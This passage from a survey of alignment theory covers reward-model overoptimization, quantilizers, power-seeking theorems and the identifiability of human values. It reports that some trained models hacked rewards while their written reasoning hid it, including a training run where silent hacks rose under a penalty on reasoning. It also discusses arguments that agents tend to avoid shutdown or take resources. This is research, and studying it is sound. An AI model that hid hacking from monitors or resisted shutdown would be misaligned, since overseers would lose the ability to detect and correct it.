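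They proved the opposite result for light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. If true value has no upper limit, the best policy's expected true value grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues then examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

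Random samples contain few extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found would be a poor way to exploit the theorem. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

This is fairly good evidence that those two reward models were safe from this failure. It is weaker evidence about the errors, because Kwa and colleagues measured total scores and inferred that the errors had light tails too. Their search also covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A reward based on real-world results, such as profit, may have much heavier tails than the score a network gives a text.

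### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had already measured in 2022 what happens as optimization increases. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the larger model.

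One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. The divergence from the original policy is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The reward first rises and then falls, with a peak at d = a/(2b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the results are:

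| d | Number of samples n | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, six samples give three quarters of the greatest possible gain, so a cautious developer loses little by stopping early. Taking 24 million samples would be no better than using the first answer.

Gao and colleagues found the formula by fitting different curves to their data. They then tested it by using results for up to 1,000 samples to predict results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar formula, d(a − b ln d), with different constants. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true reward available at a given divergence.

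The simplest theory, which assumes independent normal error, wrongly predicted that true reward would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in true reward mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are much too long. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails, suspect that the error depends on true value. The tail theorems identify both possibilities, but researchers needed experiments to learn that the error was not both independent and normal.

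*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the amount of data. They proved for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

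σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K beyond roughly ln(pM) therefore brings no further benefit. For best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many samples. But data brings sharply diminishing returns: if p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the bound by only about 40 per cent.

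They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. But for the smallest proxy, a curve that grew with ln M fitted about as well, and noisy labels made the fit somewhat worse. The experiment supports the theory's account of how the limit grows, but developers still have to measure the constants.

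The proof also shows why true reward declines. If the proxy's score for each response equals the expected true reward given all the data, then maximizing that score can't lower true reward on average, and excess optimization is only wasted. A decline means that the proxy scores some responses higher than the data justify, and whether it does so depends on how the particular network has learned.

These curves don't show what stronger models will do. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that could. They found that a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

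### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit optimization without knowing anything about the tails. Her method, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might ordinarily do. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 1 per cent.

A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, however badly the proxy misjudges some actions. A KL penalty gives no such protection because it limits an average over all outputs. In the earlier example, a policy with a very small divergence raised the probability of a large error from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100. A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent could raise it to at most 1 in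 10 million.

Best-of-n sampling has the same property with n in place of 1/q, since the chosen answer must be one of n draws from the original model. The true reward still declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The guarantee limits how much more often disasters happen, but it doesn't ensure that the optimization helps.

A quantilizer gives up some of the benefit of optimization when the proxy is good. If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, picking from the top 1 per cent gives an expected true value of about 1.9, while picking from the top millionth gives about 3.5. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find anything that the base distribution almost never produces. If 1 ordinary attempt in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent succeeds at most once in 10 million attempts, so it sacrifices much of what makes a highly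 capable system attractive.

The third drawback is that the remaining risk may still be too high. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer may cause one in 10,000. Over a thousand independent decisions, the chance of a disaster could be almost 10 per cent. Developers also need a base distribution whose rare actions are safe enough to be made more likely, which is hard to verify for a large neural network. The theorem's guarantee holds for every q, but developers have to choose q by deciding how much risk and how much lost performance to accept.

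### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change how a proxy relates to its target, rather than only selecting from existing outputs. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. If developers reward a model for reasoning that shows no such signs, the model can improve its score either by hacking less or by leaving the hacking out of its reasoning.

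OpenAI had found earlier, in *CoT Monitoring*, that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward can produce more capable and better aligned agents when optimization is light. An ordinary KL penalty may also affect what models write. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with such a penalty learned to hack while their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that openly planning a hack departs further from what the original model would have written.

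*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a case in which Google had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but hacking-associated features became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

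Google's indirect measure of total hacking rose, which suggests that the penalty did more than eliminate some of the openly discussed hacks. That alone would also have raised the silent share, but total hacking would have fallen. If the number of hacks grew in line with the measure, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

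Google could have known from theory that this was possible, since almost every proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But no theorem about tails or divergence predicts that silent hacks would rise from about a ninth of the total to more than a third. Google could discover that only by checking the solutions as well as the reasoning. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

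## Do most goals favour seeking power?

Power-seeking theorems imply that, under certain conditions, most goals favour staying switched on and keeping options open. They assume almost nothing about an agent's goal, whereas theorems about proxies assume that it differs from what people want.

Before the idea was formalised mathematically, Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Their candidates include survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping the final goal unchanged. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will make none if somebody destroys it, and fewer if somebody gives it a different goal. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these intermediate goals, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial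 agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many or all of the candidates are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The theorems avoid some of this difficulty by treating a goal as a function that assigns a number to each state or outcome. An option then promotes the goal better if the agent can expect a higher total from taking it.

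### A counting example

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and pick any of n other final states. Nobody knows its goal, so let each state's reward come independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, and each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore the best choice with probability 1/(n + 1), which is a third for 2 alternatives, about 9 per cent for 10, and 1 per cent for 99.

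An agent usually does better by staying on, because that gives it more states to choose from. This doesn't require the agent to fear being shut down, and it holds whatever the shape of the distribution over goals.

Small changes to the example remove the effect. If the agent cares only about whether it is running, all n states have the same reward, and shutdown is best half the time however large n is. The probability is also a half if the agent gets one of the n states at random instead of choosing, provided the distribution of rewards is symmetric around its average. If the agent cares only about the next moment, and staying on always leads first to the same corridor, it compares only two states. So n has to count states that the agent values separately, can choose between and is patient enough to wait for.

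### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, which doesn't assume independent rewards and considers whole futures instead of final states. For each policy, they recorded how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The records for all available policies form the agent's option set. One action leaves more options open than another if the option set after it contains a copy of the option set after the other, where the copy is made by swapping the labels of some states.

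*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, rearranges the rewards, using a simplified game of Pac-Man as an example. Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. The table shows every way of assigning rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
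|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six arrangements favour survival, and the same is true of any three different numbers. In the theorems, "most reward functions" means that for any reward function, even one that favours death, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger option set as favour the smaller one. Each rearrangement counts equally, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

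They also defined a measure of power:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is an average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle permanently in either of two states has a power of 2/3, and one that offers n such choices has a power of n/(n + 1).

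In a complicated environment, one set of options rarely contains an exact copy of another. This requirement is easier to meet if the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only the states and cycles in which it can settle matter. Most reward functions then favour avoiding shutdown if the agent could settle in either of two other states.

The same reasoning applies to any other single resting place. A robot that can stop anywhere in a room will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre. But it can pass through the centre and leave, while shutdown is permanent. Turner and colleagues also give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This is possible because they measure power as an average, which a minority of reward functions can raise.

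### Agents that don't maximize

Turner later regretted focusing on optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if, whenever a setting such as a reward function makes it choose from a small set of outcomes, rearranging that setting can make it choose from a larger set instead. If n different rearrangements always do this, and never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one. This gives the fraction n/(n + 1) again.

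One example is a satisficer, an agent that picks at random from the outcomes it considers good enough. Suppose Pac-Man accepts anything worth at least 5. In four of the six arrangements, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so Pac-Man survives half the time. In the other two, only the fruits are acceptable, so it always survives. On average, Pac-Man survives two thirds of the time, as often as when maximizing.

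Turner's theorem also covers quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, so limiting optimization pressure doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to seek power. The theorem doesn't cover a quantilizer that starts from ordinary human behaviour, because that starting distribution already favours some outcomes whatever the reward function is. It also doesn't cover a program that always goes left or a system that only imitates people.

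Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to trained agents using Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards will retarget it to the rooms beyond. A better algorithm could explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it trained an agent to stay in the first room and take the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would train one that leaves. At least half of the reward arrangements therefore favour leaving.

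The theorem holds for learners of any capability, but a weak learner may not be retargetable enough to meet its condition. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people value methods that can teach many different tasks.

The result also depends on what gets rearranged. At the start of the game the player has five actions. Suppose climbing down a ladder were the only one that didn't lead to death. If the agent cared only about the actions themselves, it would favour a fatal action under four fifths of the arrangements, but if it cared about where it ended up, it would favour climbing down under most of them.

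### Goals that fit the training data

Developers don't choose goals at random, and training might eliminate the dangerous ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examined this possibility in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They call a goal training-compatible if the trained agent's behaviour in the situations it met during training is optimal under that goal. Several goals can be training-compatible at once. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible goals, and when the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

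Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. The agent can shut down and receive the reward for the shutdown state once, or carry on to states it can visit repeatedly. Since training never involved any of these states, changing their rewards leaves the goal just as consistent with the training data.

If shutdown is best under some goal, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any state the agent could visit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of these states produces another compatible goal, under which the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

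The value of n depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If the discount factor is 0.9, a state where the agent can remain counts only if it is at most 22 steps away. At 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

The theorem assumes that training selects at random among the compatible goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that the theorem therefore still relies on an idealization, now about compatibility with training rather than optimality. The CoinRun agent is a reason to doubt that the selection is random. It ran to the end of new levels because it applied what it had learned about the ends of earlier ones. It did not behave as though each unfamiliar state had a random value. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which rules out goals such as finishing a job quickly, where every extra step receives a negative reward.

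The theorem shows that an agent can behave perfectly in training and still resist shutdown later. To predict whether it will resist, researchers need to know how it generalises from its training.

### From useful to catastrophic

Avoiding shutdown is still a long way from taking over the world. Thorstad thinks the usual argument for catastrophe runs together three claims:

- Some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
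- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first because agents can have several goals, like the person who could use more money but won't rob a bank. The third doesn't follow from the second either, since most people want money and some influence but very few try to rule the world. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open, and only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

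Their measure of power gives some reason for caution about the third claim. When rewards are uniformly distributed, going from one option to two raises an agent's power by about 0.17, but going from ten to eleven raises it by less than 0.01. An agent with plenty of options might gain too little from extra ones to justify fighting for them. But if a few outcomes are vastly better than the rest, extra options stay valuable even when the agent already has many.

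An earlier model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proposed in 2015, deals more directly with taking resources. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides a universe into regions. An agent moves resources between regions and maximizes the sum of the values it places on the regions. A plan is a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent invests in a region and sometimes more. If the agent doesn't care about a region and could use the proceeds of a cheap lunch there to do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, this still holds when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

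Their example is a universe of bits, each of which is full, spent or disordered. The agent gains a unit of energy by disordering a full bit, and can use that unit to refill a spent one. It values only full bits. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to each one in an uninhabited region and 0.9 to each one where humans live. Using a full bit from the humans' region to refill a spent bit in the uninhabited region then loses 0.9 and gains 1, so the agent drains the humans' region completely if there are enough spent bits to refill elsewhere. If the weight where humans live is 1.1 instead, the agent drains the uninhabited region to refill bits in theirs.

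So an agent that cares about people almost as much as it should can still take everything they have. But Thorstad objects that designers would presumably give the human region a high weight, and that they could limit how much the agent values further gains. The all-or-nothing result comes from valuing every extra unit equally, as when happiness and beauty are traded at a constant rate.

### Could the agent easily have had another goal?

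Thorstad also doubts that rearrangements reveal much about what an agent will do, since an agent follows the goal it has. The idea may be that an agent willing to shut down is lucky, because a slight change in its training could have given it any rearrangement of its values. Thorstad responds with the example of a person who meets an old lady at a crossing. The person might value helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange these numbers favour a crime. But it isn't mostly luck that the person helps her, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make a crime more likely.

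Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. Turner also proved a result for goals drawn from a distribution that favours short descriptions. Adding an instruction to swap some states can turn a goal that doesn't favour seeking power into one that does, so the second goal may need only a slightly longer description. If the instruction takes 20 bits, goals that favour seeking power are together at least about a millionth as likely as goals that don't. The true ratio could be much higher, but a bound this weak can't support a forecast of catastrophe.

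Thorstad's example of the old lady is persuasive because people know a lot about how humans acquire values. They know less about how AI systems acquire them, so the example doesn't show that training will work equally well.

### Is power one of the convergent goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives an agent random desires and uses decision theory to work out which kinds of choice become more likely. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less up to chance, preserving one's desires, and having more choices later. There is no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

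The bias against chance appears only when there are more than two options. Suppose that one option leads to a known outcome and each of two others leads to one of thousands of outcomes at random. The good and bad possibilities within each gamble roughly cancel out, so both gambles have an expected value close to the average. The known outcome is above average half the time, so it is the best option about half the time instead of a third. An attempt to seize power would leave much to chance, so this bias may count against trying, even though complete control would leave little to chance afterwards.

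The bias towards later choices applies to the counting example. But Gallow argues that disempowering people may not preserve options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

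Tarsney defends part of the original thesis. In Tarsney's model, an agent chooses between situations, each of which gives it access to certain lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). The agent maximizes expected utility, and its preferences are unknown, except that it isn't indifferent to everything. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose the situation with more power.

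A stronger result holds if the extra power extends the agent's choices in every direction, as money might if it improves the agent's chances of getting whatever it wants. The agent will then almost certainly choose the extra power, and accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival fits the general pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing.

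Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. Tarsney replies that these results aren't empty, partly because they imply that agents will take risks for power. The more serious limitation is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so the set of lotteries available after one choice rarely contains the set available after another.

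Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one situation, it can rule out one outcome and make the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving each of the others with a sixth. The table gives the best expected utility in each situation for two kinds of agent.

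| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first agent wants protection from the worst outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the best one. No definition of power that ranks one situation above the other would predict both choices.

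This difficulty largely disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation is better for any agent that maximizes expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. But whether an agent would try to gain such power depends on how well it expects to do otherwise. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An agent that expects 0.1 without seeking power gains by trying if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If it expects 0.95, it needs a chance above 95 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining overwhelming power. It is much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where many others can resist and a failed attempt would leave the agent worse off.

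More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. In Tarsney's example, a group orders a pizza, and everyone is so deferential that any member could choose the toppings, so each person has absolute power over the order. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way.

An agent could also be averse to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that someone who knows nothing about the agent's preferences should consider an attraction to power just as likely, so the general tendency may still hold. Developers are not in that position, since they can try to train the agent to be averse to seeking power.

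### How agents choose plans

Some people have tried to make the argument without assuming anything about an agent's goals. In 2023 Rob Bensinger asked readers to imagine picking a random plan that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological feat, such as running a fast emulation of a whole human brain. Shorter plans would be more likely to be picked. Bensinger expected that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, and concluded that the danger lies in the task, not in the agent.

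Turner replies that this is a different claim from instrumental convergence, because it concerns most successful plans for one goal, not most goals. It also needs an assumption about how the agent chooses a plan. Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed and 990 of them are dangerous. An agent that picks one at random will pick a dangerous plan 99 per cent of the time. An agent that first discards every plan that would hurt people will pick one of the other ten, and adding a million dangerous plans to the list would not change its choice.

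The world does limit what such an agent can achieve. If the best dangerous plan has a 95 per cent chance of success and the best safe one has 80 per cent, insisting on safety lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points. If no safe plan exists, the danger comes from the task itself. Otherwise, whether an agent accepts the lower chance depends on how it weighs success against harm, which we can't determine by counting plans.

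## Can a capable enough learner work out what people value?

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so one proposal is to have AI systems learn it by watching what people do. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy and looks for the reward function that explains it. It might help a psychologist find out what a mouse in a maze is after, or an AI system find out what its owner wants.

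A more capable learner will predict people's behaviour better, but several theorems show that even perfect prediction is not always enough to determine what people value.

### What a perfectly rational person reveals

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with an easy case. The learner understands the environment completely, knows what the person would do in every state, and knows that the person always acts optimally. Let R list the reward for each state. The observed policy π is then optimal exactly when, for every action a,

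(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The matrices P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state. The inequality requires that no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state than the person's choice does.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. If another reward function fits a person's behaviour, so does the same function with every reward doubled. Ng and Russell suggested preferring reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule selects a reward function, but the person's behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one.

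*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity about what a person values. Representational ambiguity would remain even if the learner saw the person in every possible environment. It includes the reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behavior, and changes of scale. For example, a person who values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one who values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh consider this kind superficial. Experimental ambiguity arises because a particular environment may never present the choice that would reveal what the person values, so a learner can reduce it by watching the same person in other environments.

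In one example, someone in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. They may value only x, or they may also value square y, but not enough to stop there. Moving the walls can show which is true. Suppose the person goes to y and stays there when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, but goes to x when x is 10 steps away and y is still 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, y must be worth between 48 and 53 per cent as much as x.

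An experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the person's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. It then offers each remaining state against a gamble between those two and narrows down the odds at which the person would switch. Because it can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic. In their simulations, the learner could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, when the most valuable square was worth 10.

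### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

These experiments work only if the person chooses well. Someone who always picked the worst option would give equally consistent results, and the learner would infer the opposite of what that person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption that people are rational. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward function. If the planner can be anything, any reward function fits any behaviour. Suppose a person chooses each evening whether to smoke, and always smokes. The table gives four explanations.

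| How the person plans | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does what is best | 1 | 0 | Supply cigarettes |
| Always does what is worst | −1 | 0 | Take them away |
| Smokes regardless of its value | 0 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Gives in to cravings, but otherwise chooses well | −1 | 0 | Help the person quit |

Watching the person for more evenings won't help, because all four explanations predict the same thing. The perverse planner and the one that gives in to cravings imply the same wish about cigarettes, but different wishes about nearly everything else. For example, if the person takes an umbrella when it rains, the perverse planner implies that they want to get wet.

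An AI that acts on this person's behalf can't avoid the problem by hedging. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the AI makes the person smoke with probability q. If smoking is worth 1 and not smoking is worth −1, the AI's expected regret is 2(1 − q). If the values are reversed, its expected regret is 2q. The two figures add up to 2, so one of them must be at least 1, half of the worst possible regret.

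Which explanation of people's behavior is right matters when they want an AI to do better than they do, or to pursue their goals in a different environment. It doesn't matter for an AI that only imitates them, since all the explanations lead to the same imitation.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

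Their argument starts from the fact that applying a planner to a reward function gives the person's policy. This takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. But constructing the first three explanations in the table from the policy also takes very little extra code. For example, the first needs only a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. These degenerate explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

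A second argument applies to the correct explanation of a person's behaviour, whatever it is. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner first reverses the signs back, the new planner and rewards produce the same behaviour and are about as simple. But this new explanation implies that the person wants the opposite of what they really want.

Both arguments assume a programming language in which these steps are short. Someone could invent a language that describes the correct explanation with a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ slightly in length. Learners that prefer simplicity often halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of only 10 bits would make one explanation about a thousand times as likely as another. But the theorem gives no reason to think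 that the correct explanation would be the shorter one, since, for example, picking the largest number in a list takes no more code than picking the smallest.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the correct explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human irrationality has many details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the argument about reversed values doesn't depend on it.

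### Models of people that are slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume a simple planner, such as one that always acts optimally. Another common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action a in state s is proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

Random mistakes can make a person's values easier to infer, because how often they choose the better option shows how much more they value it. Perfect choices would show only which option is better. If β is 1 and someone picks one of two options 88 per cent of the time, that option must be worth 2 points more to them than the other. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, also resolves the ambiguity for a class of agents whose behaviour is partly random.

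But real people fit none of these models exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in each model still let a learner find a reward function with the right optimal policies. If the model assumes perfect optimality, no errors do. The Boltzmann-rational model leads to such a reward function as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. A smoker who would rather not smoke but smokes most evenings breaks this condition.

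They also found that the standard models can't guarantee the right answer if the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions affect the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a small error of this kind can do a great deal of harm, contrary to the earlier presumption. They measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred and true reward functions about 0.5 apart, which means the two are almost unrelated.

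Suppose, for example, that a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and infers a reward of 9,900 for entering a room and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. Under that assumption the two cancel out, because 0.99 × 10,000 is 9,900. With the person's real discount factor of 0.98, the penalty counts for only 9,800, so each visit to the room appears to be worth 100. If the reward and penalty were a thousand times larger, each visit would appear to be worth 100,000. An AI that planned with the inferred reward function and the real discount factor might spend nearly all its time entering and leaving the room.

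This is a worst case, and a learner that avoided huge rewards that cancel out would not make this mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might help, but only if the restricted set still includes the true one. Their theorems don't show how often learners would go badly wrong on data from real people.

People's discounting may also be inconsistent. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better than a constant discount factor. In their example, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. Before the person joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile.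 Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better.

People with these same values could behave in three ways. Someone who sticks to the original plan joins and exercises. Someone who doesn't foresee the change of mind joins and then goes home, and someone who does foresee it never joins. Even if the learner knows exactly how the person discounts and deals with such changes of mind, behaviour doesn't settle what would be best for the person by a consistent standard. Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly all environments of the type they study, some other reward function produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a constant discount factor. (The exception is a factor that matches the person's own discounting over the first step.)

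### What human text adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers learners that assume only that simpler explanations are more likely, so it doesn't rule out knowing what someone wants. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hoped to use people's agreement about irrationality to build some of them into machines.

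Language models may learn many of these assumptions from human writing. Novels, medical advice and conversations between friends often describe smokers who wish they could stop. A model that predicts such text well can describe what a particular smoker probably wants, without first separating the smoker's planner from their reward function.

This is not strictly a counterexample to the theorem, because writing is also behaviour. Every book ever published is compatible with the hypothesis that people always write the opposite of what they want. Developers who rely on text must therefore assume that people mostly mean what they say about their values. This assumption is modest and much easier to defend than a complete model of human irrationality. If it holds, there is little reason to fear that a learner will conclude that people always choose what they value least.

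Text is less useful for choosing among reasonable explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle. People even describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. A model that has read all these views still needs some way to choose between them. It may choose wrongly, and a highly capable system could then optimize a proxy that only approximates people's values.

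### Knowing values and acting on them

Even a model that knew exactly what people value might not act accordingly, because its own goals could be different. Amin and Singh mention marketers who study visitors to a website to learn how much they value various offers. A marketer could use that knowledge to give the visitors what they want or to charge them as much as possible.
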